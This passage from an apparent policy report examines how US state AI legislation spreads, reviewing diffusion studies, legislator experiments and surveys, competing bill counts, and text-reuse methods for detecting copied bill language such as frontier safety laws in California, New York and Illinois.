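Comparing pairs of states, however, can suggest many acts of copying that never happened, because a state that adopts a popular policy for its own reasons becomes more similar to every state that already has it. This is less of a concern if states move towards the programs that succeeded, since states acting on their own would have no special reason to favor those programs. But states may also recognize a good design independently.

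Conditions for learning were unusually good in this case because every state was working on the same federal program, each could choose some of its own design, and results appeared within a few years. State AI laws also vary, but their results do not appear as quickly.

### Has party overtaken geography?

For decades, most researchers studied one policy at a time. By the time Daniel Mallinson reviewed this work in *Growth and Gaps* (2021), there were hundreds of such studies. They tend to use the same basic predictors: adoptions by neighbors, ideology, party control, the state's economy, and how professional its legislature is. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa 2025) reports that researchers who find no influence from other states can have trouble publishing the result. Published studies therefore probably make diffusion look more common than it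 is.

The State Policy Innovation and Diffusion (SPID) database, which Frederick Boehmke and colleagues published in 2020, made it easier to compare many policies at once. It combines earlier collections that go back to Walker's, and gives the year in which each state adopted each of more than 700 policies. It does not cover repeals, the wording of laws or the progress of bills.

Studies that count only adopted laws leave out failed bills, so they can miss much of a state's influence. They treat a state where a bill failed by one vote the same as a state where nobody introduced one. If California's AI law led 20 legislatures to debate a copy and all 20 rejected it, a study of adoptions would find that California had no influence.

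DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, combined 549 policies from SPID with 53 that economists had studied. For each of the 48 contiguous states, they identified three groups, each containing a third of the other states: the nearest, the most similar in population and economy, and the most similar in presidential voting. They also grouped states by which party, if either, held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. They then measured how well a policy's adoption within each group predicted whether a state would adopt it next.

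Their measure compares the number of adopters in a group with the number expected by chance. Suppose 16 states have adopted a policy. If 5 of them are among a state's 15 nearest states, the measure is close to 0, because random spread would put about 5 there. If 10 are, it is close to 1.

In the 1970s, a rise from 0 to 1 on the scale of adoption by nearby states was associated with about 43 percent higher odds that a state would adopt a law. The same rise among states that voted alike was associated with only about 11 percent higher odds. By the 2010s, the figures were 52 percent for nearby states and 62 percent for states that voted alike. Party control was the strongest predictor. When one party ran a state's whole government, heavy adoption by other states run by that party was associated with about 90 percent higher odds. States with divided governments did not follow each other.

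Party has therefore become a stronger predictor than geography, although in these data geography matters about as much as it ever did. Mallinson reported in another paper from 2021 that geography had become less important, so researchers agree more that politics has become more important than that geography has become less so.

DellaVigna and Kim tested whether politicians are simply responding to voters, whose views may now differ more by party than by region. Adding surveys of voters' policy opinions and data on migration between states to the model weakened the effects of geography and voting, but hardly changed the effect of party control. They also looked at states where one party took full control of a previously divided government. From 1990 to 2020, these states became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy that leaned towards the new governing party than one that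 leaned the other way. That is a large change, since the average chance of adopting a policy in a given year was only about 5 percent. The same switch had no partisan effect from 1950 to 1989.

These results are good evidence that parties now shape which laws a state adopts, but weaker evidence about why, because DellaVigna and Kim had no data on how ideas spread between states. Politicians may copy their own party. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) suggests that Democrats do this with cannabis and gun laws, and Republicans with voter identification laws and abortion bans. Politicians may also learn from results but trust only those from their own side. Or the same donors and advocacy groups may bring the same bill to every state that their party controls.

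DellaVigna and Kim also simulated how an invented policy would spread from California. Under the 1990s estimates, it spread mostly through the West. Under the 2010s estimates, it spread mainly to the Northeast, Oregon and Washington, and was less likely than before to reach Utah and Arizona. New York and Illinois, the next two states to pass frontier safety laws, fit the newer pattern in that Democrats controlled both state governments.

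New laws now spread faster than they used to, but not necessarily to more states. After 2000, the share of laws adopted by 11 to 20 states within ten years rose substantially, while the share adopted by more than 20 did not change. A partisan AI law could likewise pass quickly in the states that one party controls and then stall.

The study gives less support to the older idea that large, rich states lead and others follow. California introduced the most policies, but Connecticut was also near the top, and Texas and Florida were in the middle. Neither population nor income generally predicted which states went first.

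### Federal influence without preemption

Congress may affect what states do just by discussing a subject. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical* describes this kind of influence as little-studied. McCann, Shipan and Volden examined it in *Top-Down Federalism* (2015), again using antismoking laws. They found that congressional hearings and bills could encourage states to act even when Congress passed nothing, particularly in states with professional legislatures and strong health advocates.

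Congressional attention to AI might have the same effect, but the comparison with smoking is imperfect. Hearings on the dangers of smoking gave state legislators a reason to restrict it. A hearing on whether to preempt state AI laws draws attention to AI, but it also gives legislators reason to think Congress may override the laws they pass.

Federal money is a stronger inducement, though party now affects how states respond to it. DellaVigna and Kim compared two expansions of public health insurance. After Medicaid began in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined. When the Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the federal government at first paid the whole cost of covering newly eligible people, and later 90 percent. Many Republican states still declined, even though a larger share of their residents would have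 benefited. Federal grants for testing AI rules could also divide the states by party.

State policies can also become national. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, followed 170 policies that began in the states. Eighty-one of them became national through Congress, the courts or the president. They tried to predict which policies would do so using 40 features, such as the subject of the policy and the wealth and ideology of the states that adopted it first. Their best model was right 57 percent of the time. Guessing that no policy would become national would have been right 52 percent of the time.

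There was also no typical number of states that had to act first. The average was about 25, but the policies that became national were spread almost evenly between those with only a few adopters and those adopted by nearly every state. Congress could therefore act after only three state laws, and it might not act even after 30.

Connor and Clauset had more success in predicting dates from an S-shaped curve. Using only the first ten states to allow same-sex marriage, their model correctly gave 2015 as the most likely year for national legalization, but they already knew the answer. When they forecast the national legalization of recreational marijuana, half of the predictions fell in or before 2023, and it had not happened by the end of that year.

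The study covers only state policies that the federal government adopted as its own, so its results are little help in judging the likelihood of a federal law that replaces state AI rules with a weaker standard or with nothing.

### Why three adopters are too few

Mallinson and Jansa tested how much a diffusion study's findings depend on when the study is done. They ran a standard event history model on each of 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted. They began with only the early adopters, then repeatedly added later ones and reran the model until they reached the end of the data.

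The estimated influence of neighbors changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted the policy, and sometimes switched from positive to negative. It was statistically significant in at least one run for only 22 of the 83 policies, even though each policy was tested several times. Berry and Berry's result for lotteries held as the number of adopting states grew to 44. A 2018 study found that medical marijuana laws spread between states with similar ideologies, but that pattern disappeared when the researchers added later adoptions.

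One reason is that early and late adopters often have different motives and circumstances. The first few states may have unusual resources or a strong local interest in the subject, while later ones may respond to public opinion or pressure to conform. A study done early can therefore be accurate about the first states but wrong about later ones.

Waiting to study laws until they have spread widely creates the opposite problem, because it leaves out those that never do. For example, only four states had joined the Health Care Compact, a conservative response to the Affordable Care Act, when researchers examined it in 2016. Studies that leave out such policies cannot explain why some spread to only a few states.

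A model of frontier safety laws would be based on three adoptions in fewer than 100 rows of data. California, New York and Illinois are all large, wealthy states that Democrats control, so the model could not separate the effects of size, wealth and party control. No two of them share a border, so each would have zero adopting neighbors in the data. The model would therefore show no sign of influence from neighbors, even though New York copied passages from California's law. Desmarais (2014) describes a similar case, in which New Jersey and Maryland modeled energy and emissions policies on California's. Yearly data would also date both the California and New York laws to 2025, so the model could not show which state had influenced the other.

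## Experiments and surveys with lawmakers

With only three frontier safety laws to study, researchers can't tell from adoption dates whether legislators learn from other states. But they can run experiments on lawmakers, choosing at random who receives a piece of information and then comparing how the groups respond.

Volden and colleagues identified a problem: governments acting independently can look as if they learned from each other. Experiments deal with this by randomly choosing which officials get which information, so the groups differ only in that information and by chance. Suppose 40 percent of officials who read a description of another city's policy ask for details, and 55 percent ask when the description adds that the policy worked. If the groups are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, the news of success caused the 15-point difference.

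### Learning from the other party

Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, ran two experiments within national surveys of US municipal officials. Each official read a short description of how other cities had handled zoning or home foreclosures, and could ask to learn more. The researchers varied whether the description stressed the policy's success and which party's officials had adopted it.

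Officials ideologically inclined to oppose a policy were less willing to learn about it. They became more willing if they read that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Officials who would normally favor such a policy showed less interest when the other party had adopted it.

The response to success is what the learning theory predicts, but the response to party is harder to interpret. A Republican mayor who follows other Republicans may just be emulating them. But the mayor may also reasonably assume that other Republicans want similar results, so their choices are evidence of whether the policy would suit the mayor's own city.

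Frontier safety laws currently have neither advantage with Republican legislators, because only Democratic states have passed them and nobody knows yet whether they work. If state legislators behave like the officials in these experiments, a frontier law in one Republican state could do more to interest other Republicans than a fourth law in a Democratic state. A federal moratorium would make such a law much less likely. However, zoning and foreclosures are local matters with visible results, and state legislators voting on AI may face more pressure from their parties and industry.

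### An email experiment on AI policy

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested which messages about AI get state legislators' attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. Each office received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar for legislators.

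The six messages combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing AI. Some offices received a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Half of the messages emphasized economic and technological competition, and half emphasized ethics.

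Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Engagement was 28 percent higher than in the control group with expert information and 34 percent higher with a story. They concluded that stories work as well as expert information, since the two results were so close. The ethical and economic messages also did equally well, and they wrote in a 2024 article about the experiment that this was true regardless of party.

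These are relative increases, so the absolute effect depends on how many offices in the control group responded. If 5 percent did, expert information would raise that to 6.4 percent and a story to 6.7 percent. Part of the increase may come from the links themselves, because a fact sheet or a story about an arrest is probably more tempting to open than an organization's website.

Offices responded more in legislatures with longer sessions and more staff, and in states that had little experience with AI policy. The researchers could not assign these traits at random, so other differences between the states could explain both results. If the pattern is real, legislatures with few staff are less likely to engage with outside information, even though they have the most to gain from it. *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2026), a project at Rutgers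 University, found that very few state legislators have a background in AI, so most depend on other people's expertise.

The experiment is good evidence about what gets legislators' attention, but much weaker evidence about how policies spread between states. It mainly compared stories, facts and a description of the think tank. It did not test whether legislators respond to another state's AI law or to proof that such a law works. It also took place a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators now hear about AI much more often, so an email about it may have less effect.

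### How AI became a party issue

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), followed up the email campaign by inviting the same legislators to answer survey questions about AI in late 2021 and early 2022. They received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. No California office responded.

About 65 percent of the legislators surveyed thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable.

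Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about how to regulate. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8 percent wanted industry to regulate itself. The parties also differed over particular uses of AI. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, but only 18 percent of Republicans did.

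The large differences between the parties are more reliable than their apparent agreement. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance alone could easily produce a party gap of up to about 18 percentage points. A real gap of 10 points would probably not have been statistically significant. Legislators who answered the emailed survey about AI may also be more interested in regulating it than those who did not.

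To see how legislators acted, Jacobson and colleagues identified 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most encouraged AI, set up a study or built state expertise. Six created new rules, and the researchers examined the hearings and votes on five of these.

| Law | What it required | What shaped the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of tools that estimate a defendant's risk before trial | Supporters moved from racial bias to transparency | Unanimous |
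| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when employers use AI to review video interviews | Both parties saw notice as a light requirement | Broad support in both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers that let AI alone decide whom to interview | Some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Testing and reporting by insurers on discrimination | Civil rights and consumer groups faced the insurance industry | Party line |
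| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition systems for police and schools, with interim rules | Six academics supported it, while users of the technology were divided | Support from both parties |

Jacobson and colleagues identified four features that could split the parties: how supporters define the problem, how the bill tackles it, who testifies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. The parties divided over bills that dealt with racial discrimination, put new burdens on businesses, or set civil rights groups against an established industry. Transparency, academic witnesses, and limits on government's own use of AI made agreement easier.

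Supporters could sometimes choose a bill's policy area, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". The Colorado facial recognition bill, for example, covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from being only about criminal justice.

Industry did not always oppose regulation either. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill. Its members earn money when defendants have to post bail, and the risk assessment tools threatened to replace that system. A business threatened by AI can therefore win Republican support for a rule.

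Several features changed at once, so it is difficult to tell which mattered most. The two Colorado bills differed in subject, opponents and witnesses. Idaho offers a closer comparison because the argument changed while a single bill was moving through the legislature. But the sponsor also agreed to remove a requirement that the tools be shown to be free of bias, so legislators may have supported the bill because it required less. All five bills became law, so if party conflict usually keeps AI bills from passing, this sample understates the conflict.

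Even the agreement may not last. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats accepted light rules as a first step, whereas some Republicans may have accepted them to head off stricter ones. Frontier safety laws have some of the features that made agreement easier, including a new kind of risk and a heavy reliance on disclosure. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits of some large developers (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a press release from a technology trade association). If the earlier pattern holds, audits are more likely than disclosure to divide the parties.

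### Lawmakers' views since 2022

There appears to be no national survey of state legislators from 2025 or 2026 to compare with this one. The best evidence on how opinion changed after ChatGPT's release comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

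This doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea that AI was becoming more partisan, because the question was only whether government should regulate AI. Democrats still supported most specific policies more than Republicans did, even though the two parties had similar views of AI's effects. The state survey had also found shared concern but disagreement over remedies.

A small Ohio poll suggests that some of this pattern has lasted. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), 40 state legislators answered an anonymous survey in March 2026. The percentages imply that 15 were Democrats and 25 were Republicans.

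| Who should regulate AI? | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 73% | 28% |
| States | 7% | 40% |
| Undecided | 20% | 24% |
| Nobody | 0% | 8% |

Only two Republicans opposed all regulation, but the parties disagreed about who should regulate. Ohio Republicans preferred state regulation and Democrats preferred federal, even though a Republican White House wanted to override state laws. One possible reason is that Republicans controlled the Ohio legislature, so Democrats there had little hope of shaping a state law. Support for federal regulation also doesn't imply support for preemption. A Democrat who wanted federal minimum standards that states could exceed would have given the same answer as one who wanted federal law to limit what states could require.

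In 2025, 260 state lawmakers (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) signed a letter asking the Senate to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, according to the announcement *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The signers were fewer than 4 percent of all state legislators, and they chose to sign, so the letter isn't evidence of how common their view was. Some may have wanted to protect their state's power without supporting any particular AI rule.

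Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) also describes state legislators of both parties coming together on AI regulation, unlike members of Congress. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that states were regulating AI despite the president's warnings, but had stepped back from earlier, broader attempts. Narrower bills may be part of why the parties can still agree.

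### From interest to votes

Clicking a link takes a few seconds and does not commit a legislator to anything. The person who clicks may be an assistant, or an opponent of regulation who wants to know what the other side is planning. A message can also get attention without winning support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. The stories in the AI experiment might have had the same effect on some readers, whose clicks would still have counted as successes.

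The experiments with municipal officials are more convincing about what keeps officials from learning about other cities' policies than about what leads to a new law. An official who declines to read about a policy is unlikely to be persuaded by its results, but one who agrees to read about it may still reject it.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, about an experiment that came closer to measuring real decisions. Zelizer met about 75 legislators in one southern state and briefed each on four real bills chosen at random from 16. The briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor a bill, which is a public commitment, so information can change what legislators do as well as what they read. But Zelizer worked for a caucus inside the legislature, and its members had more reason to trust those briefings than an email from an outside group.

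Survey answers predict votes better when the question resembles a bill. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 96 percent of legislators supported "careful management" of AI, but only 45 percent said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. The second figure is more relevant to frontier safety laws, but even that question did not mention penalties, cost or companies lobbying against the bill.

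Legislators also have to care enough about a problem to act on it. Members of both parties may tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, but Democrats have been much more likely to introduce bills. Brookings, another think tank, counted 173 state AI bills introduced by Democrats in 2025 and 84 by Republicans, although Republicans held more than half of all state legislative seats. Only three bills were bipartisan.

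## What statistics and shared wording show about state AI bills

Brookings counted 260 state AI bills up to late June 2025. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives 1,208 for the whole year. Most legislatures finish work by the end of June, so the difference probably comes mainly from what each organization counts as an AI bill. Politicians cite these totals in the debate over preemption, often without saying what the totals include.

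### Bills and laws by year

MultiState, which tracks legislation for paying clients, counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had already introduced 1,561, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). States enacted 99 of the 2024 bills and 145 of the 2025 bills, so the share that became law fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent.

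The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps a separate database, which had only a little over 800 bills for 2026 on March 20, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, has a much narrower count. It covers bills that could affect private companies' AI and leaves out those that only mention AI in passing, update criminal codes, support job training or create task forces. Brookings had raised its own 2025 total to 386 by October 20, and *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure.

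No full-year count of the state AI laws enacted in 2026 appears to exist yet. The latest figure, from a New York University research center, is 109 laws by July 1 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The count excludes the Illinois frontier law, which the governor signed five days later, and the California laws on chatbots and digital replicas that Jones mentions.

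| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Nearly anything related to AI, including study groups, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition | 1,208 bills, 145 laws | 1,561 bills by March |
| NCSL, reported by Free State Foundation | Bills in its AI database | More than 1,000 bills | More than 800 bills by March 20 |
| Brennen | AI laws, with data center laws counted separately | 159 laws | 109 laws by July 1 |
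| Denford and colleagues | AI bills in about 20 categories | 386 bills by October 20 | |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private companies' AI | 210 bills, of which 20 passed | |

Dates and procedure also affect the totals. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 1,136 bills and 136 laws in November, before the last bills of the year came in. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over. In the other 21, a sponsor has to reintroduce an unfinished bill, so one proposal can count in both years' totals. New York's RAISE Act had a separate number in each chamber, so it could count as two bills but only one law.

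David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited "1,200" AI bills as a sign that the fifty states were each taking a different approach. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied that only 26 of the laws enacted by late 2025 directly regulated AI companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* supports that reply. Of the 144 laws in its year-end breakdown, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 imposed no duties, and 22 applied only to government. The remaining 28 put duties on private developers or users of AI, most of them narrow. The figure of 28 is a better guide than 1,200 to what companies face, though complying with one broad law can cost a company more than complying with twenty narrow ones.

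Brennen counted 29 states with new AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 39 in the same period of 2025, and suggests that federal threats of preemption may have discouraged some states from acting. The legislative calendar explains part of the drop, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

The statistics don't clearly show that the threat of losing federal broadband money deterred states from enacting AI laws. The president's executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to explore withholding that money from states with "onerous" AI laws. States without a new AI law had more of it at stake, an average of $921 million compared with $742 million. But California had not yet enacted an AI law in 2026, and counting it among the states with new laws reverses the difference. Party also made little difference. Among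 states where one party controlled the whole government, 61 percent of Republican states and 69 percent of Democratic ones had enacted AI laws.

### What predicts an AI law

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues published the first statistical results on state AI laws in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. They used the NCSL list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, of which states enacted 27. Their event history models had 15 predictors, including each state's economy, politics, education levels and neighbors.

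Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65 percent lower odds of a state adopting its first AI law. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators don't want to be seen promoting a technology that voters link to lost jobs. But unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut short many legislative sessions. High inflation was also associated with fewer laws, but that evidence is even weaker because the inflation rate is national. Every state has the same value in a given year, so the model can't separate inflation from other things that changed between years.

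States under full Democratic control had about nine times the odds of enacting an AI law, but this estimate is very imprecise because 27 laws are far too few to estimate 15 effects. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly lower odds to about 100 times the odds. States with larger economies also seemed more likely to enact one. Neither the average ideology of a state's legislators nor the state's vote for Donald Trump predicted adoption.

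Parinandi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from neighboring states, whether they defined neighbors by geography or by ideology. This is weak evidence against diffusion. In the main model, the confidence interval for a geographic neighbor's effect runs from about a third of the odds of adoption to 15 times those odds, so the study could easily have missed a strong influence. The study also treats all AI laws as one policy. If Alabama sets up a commission on AI, the model estimates the effect on whether Mississippi passes any AI law, even one on an unrelated subject.

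The votes of individual legislators give clearer results because there are about 3,000 of them. Two people sorted the bills into those that protected consumers from AI and those that did not. The second group, mostly economic development bills, included Utah's 2020 law creating an AI partnership between universities and businesses. On consumer protection bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8 percent for a Democrat and 84 percent for a Republican. The parties did not clearly differ on the other bills.

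These were votes on final passage, which legislative leaders seldom hold on a bill they expect to fail, so the parties probably disagreed more than these votes show. The disagreement also grew. The parties split less on early AI votes than on the average vote on other subjects, but by 2022 they split more on AI. This fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that the content of an AI bill affects whether it splits the parties.

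### Combinations of conditions

A regression like this one estimates the separate effect of each condition, such as wealth or party. Researchers use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to find combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Suppose a researcher labels each state by whether it leans Democratic, whether it is wealthy and whether its population is young. These labels make eight possible combinations, and the researcher checks which of them go with many AI bills. If Democratic states with young populations introduce many bills whether or not they are wealthy, the researcher drops wealth and keeps "young and Democratic" as one route to the outcome, though there may be others.

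Researchers judge a route by its consistency and coverage. Suppose eight states are young and Democratic, and six of them are among the ten states nationwide that introduce many AI bills. Consistency is the share of states on the route that have the outcome, here 6/8, or 0.75. Coverage is the share of all states with the outcome that are on the route, here 6/10, or 0.6. Researchers can also score a condition by degree, so that a state counts as, say, 0.8 wealthy.

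*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) applied qualitative comparative analysis to 385 bills from 2025. It found two combinations of state traits associated with many AI bills: a young population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income with a Democratic governor. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both combinations. Nevada and Virginia had only the first, and Massachusetts and Connecticut had only the second.

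States with a Republican-leaning electorate, an older population with low incomes, or an older population with a Republican governor tended to have few bills. The states with older, low-income populations include some that lean Democratic, such as Hawaii and Maine. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states don't want to regulate AI and others lack the means. If so, federal money and expertise might lead to more lawmaking in the states that lack the means than in those that don't want to regulate.

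Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, found a similar pattern in bill counts from 43 states in 2023 and 2024. Legislatures with more staff, longer sessions and higher pay tended to produce more AI bills, especially under Democratic control. Virginia was an exception, ranking 33rd on these resources but fifth in AI bills. Texas ranked 24th on resources and seventh in AI bills.

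Neither study adjusts for the total number of bills a legislature introduces, so a state that introduces many bills on every subject can look especially interested in AI. The QCA study also divides only 50 states among 32 possible combinations of its five conditions, so many combinations contain one state or none. And because it compares each state's traits with that state's own bills, it can't show whether one state influenced another.

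The conditions for passing a bill differ from those for introducing one. In their second study, Denford and colleagues found that 39 percent of bills on governing institutions and procedures had passed, compared with 15.5 percent of bills on transparency. Bills protecting individuals had the lowest rate. States with weak business environments or few highly educated workers tended not to pass AI bills. Wealthy states with Democratic-leaning electorates introduce many AI bills but also tended not to pass them. Denford and colleagues speculate that the technology industry in those states slows bills down. However, the study counted bills still pending in October 2025 as not passed, including 80 percent of the transparency bills. Many of those could still have passed in 2026.

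### How researchers measure copying

Researchers call wording that two bills share "text reuse". They often find it with local alignment, a method biologists developed to compare molecules such as proteins. The method finds the stretch where two documents match best and ignores the rest, so it can detect a copied paragraph even in a very long bill.

One invented clause reads "A developer shall report a safety incident within 15 days", and another reads "Each large developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours". In this example, each matching word adds 2 points, and each mismatch or gap subtracts 1 point. A gap is a place where one clause has a word that the other lacks.

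| First clause | Second clause | Result | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| developer | developer | Match | +2 | 2 |
| shall | must | Mismatch | −1 | 1 |
| report | report | Match | +2 | 3 |
| a | a | Match | +2 | 5 |
| (nothing) | critical | Gap | −1 | 4 |
| safety | safety | Match | +2 | 6 |
| incident | incident | Match | +2 | 8 |
| within | within | Match | +2 | 10 |

The best alignment ends at "within", because adding "15" and "72" would lower the total to 9. A computer finds this alignment by comparing every word of one clause with every word of the other, keeping the best total for each position, and starting again from zero whenever a total would become negative. It then works back from the highest total to the beginning of the passage.

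The alignment leaves out the deadline, which is the main legal difference between the clauses. A high score is therefore evidence that two texts are related, not that they require the same thing. The method can also miss cases where a state rewords another state's idea.

Boilerplate, the standard language that appears in bills on every subject, causes false matches. For example, many bills provide that if a court strikes down one part of the law, the rest stays in effect. Researchers can delete such passages or give less weight to wording that many bills share. One common method divides the total number of bills by the number that contain the passage, then uses the natural logarithm of the result as the weight. If 400 of 1,000 bills contain a standard clause and 3 contain an unusual audit rule, the weights are about 0.9 and 5.8, so a match on the audit rule counts about six times as much.

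In *Text as Policy* (2020), Linder, Desmarais and colleagues tested alignment scores, which measure shared wording, on about 500,000 state bills. Scores were higher for bills that NCSL had classified as the same policy and for bills whose sponsors had similar ideologies. States that tended to adopt each other's policies also shared more text. These checks support using shared wording as a measure of policy similarity, but they don't show why anyone copied text.

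One reason states copy each other's bills is that their legislatures lack resources. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) found that legislatures with less staff, time and pay copied more of other states' laws. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) studied templates from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that promotes pro-business state laws. It found that legislators were more likely to use the templates if they had little time or staff to write their own bills, particularly if they already sympathized with business. This explanation doesn't fit frontier safety laws very well, because New York and Illinois have relatively well-resourced legislatures.

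### Copying in AI bills

Copying between states appears to be rare in AI bills as a whole. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a study from an April 2026 conference, compared more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. According to its abstract, the wording shared between states was mostly definitions, while bills within the same state often repeated wording. The abstract doesn't give the rates or explain how the researchers measured similarity, so it is hard to judge how rare copying between states is.

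Repeated wording within a state is expected because sponsors introduce matching bills in both chambers and reintroduce old ones. Definitions are a small part of a bill's text but can determine which companies and systems it covers. Two states can share a definition without copying each other if both took it from the same federal statute.

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) searched bills for copies of particular templates. Their project, by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They chose bills by keyword and removed those that used the keywords only in passing, such as an Arizona pornography bill that referred to facial recognition once.

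They compared these bills with three model bills. The human resources company Workday reportedly wrote one, and the others came from ALEC and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. Their program compared sentences of at least ten words and scored each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten sentences from a model bill scored at least 80 percent.

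| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That is at most 25 bills, or about 1.4 percent of the collection. The Workday result has some outside support, because journalists at The Record had already identified six bills that resembled the company's template. The program found five of them, missed the sixth, from Connecticut, and added one from Oklahoma. Pham and colleagues suggest that bad publicity may have contributed to the template's decline in 2025, but their data for that year cover less than four months.

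Similar wording doesn't show which text came first. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, yet four bills from that year resemble it. The committee may have borrowed from earlier bills, or both may have used an older source. Later amendments could also explain some of the matches, because the researchers used the latest version of each bill. The clearest case of copying from the model bill was a federal bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed it almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security.

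Searching bills for three templates also can't show whether states copied each other. Brookings reported that bills in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland closely followed Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI. By June 2025, the Illinois bill was still in committee and the other three had died there.

### Rare overall, common within a subject

Copying can be rare across AI bills as a whole but common in one kind of law, because most AI bills have little to do with each other. Pham and colleagues sorted their collection by subject and found 542 bills on generated content such as deepfakes, 531 on task forces, 335 on education and 189 on health, with some bills in more than one group. A bill on deepfakes in election advertising is unlikely to share much text with one on health insurance claims.

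How common copying appears depends on which bills a researcher compares. Suppose 600 AI bills cover ten subjects, including chatbots, with 60 bills on each. If all 60 chatbot bills used the same text and no other bill copied anything, every pair of chatbot bills would match, but those 1,770 pairs would be only about 1 percent of the 179,700 possible pairs among all the bills.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three frontier laws as sharing rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but three laws give only three pairs to compare. The conference study's period also ended too early to include the most obvious copying among them, since New York's amended law and the Illinois law both date from 2026.

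Copying may become even harder to see overall as bills become more specialized. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that bills covering many uses of AI were harder to find in 2026, and that legislators were writing separate bills for subjects such as health care and employment. Within a subject, legislators can still follow states that acted earlier. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, and Brennen found that most of them built on California's and New York's 2025 laws.

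### Shared sources in school guidance

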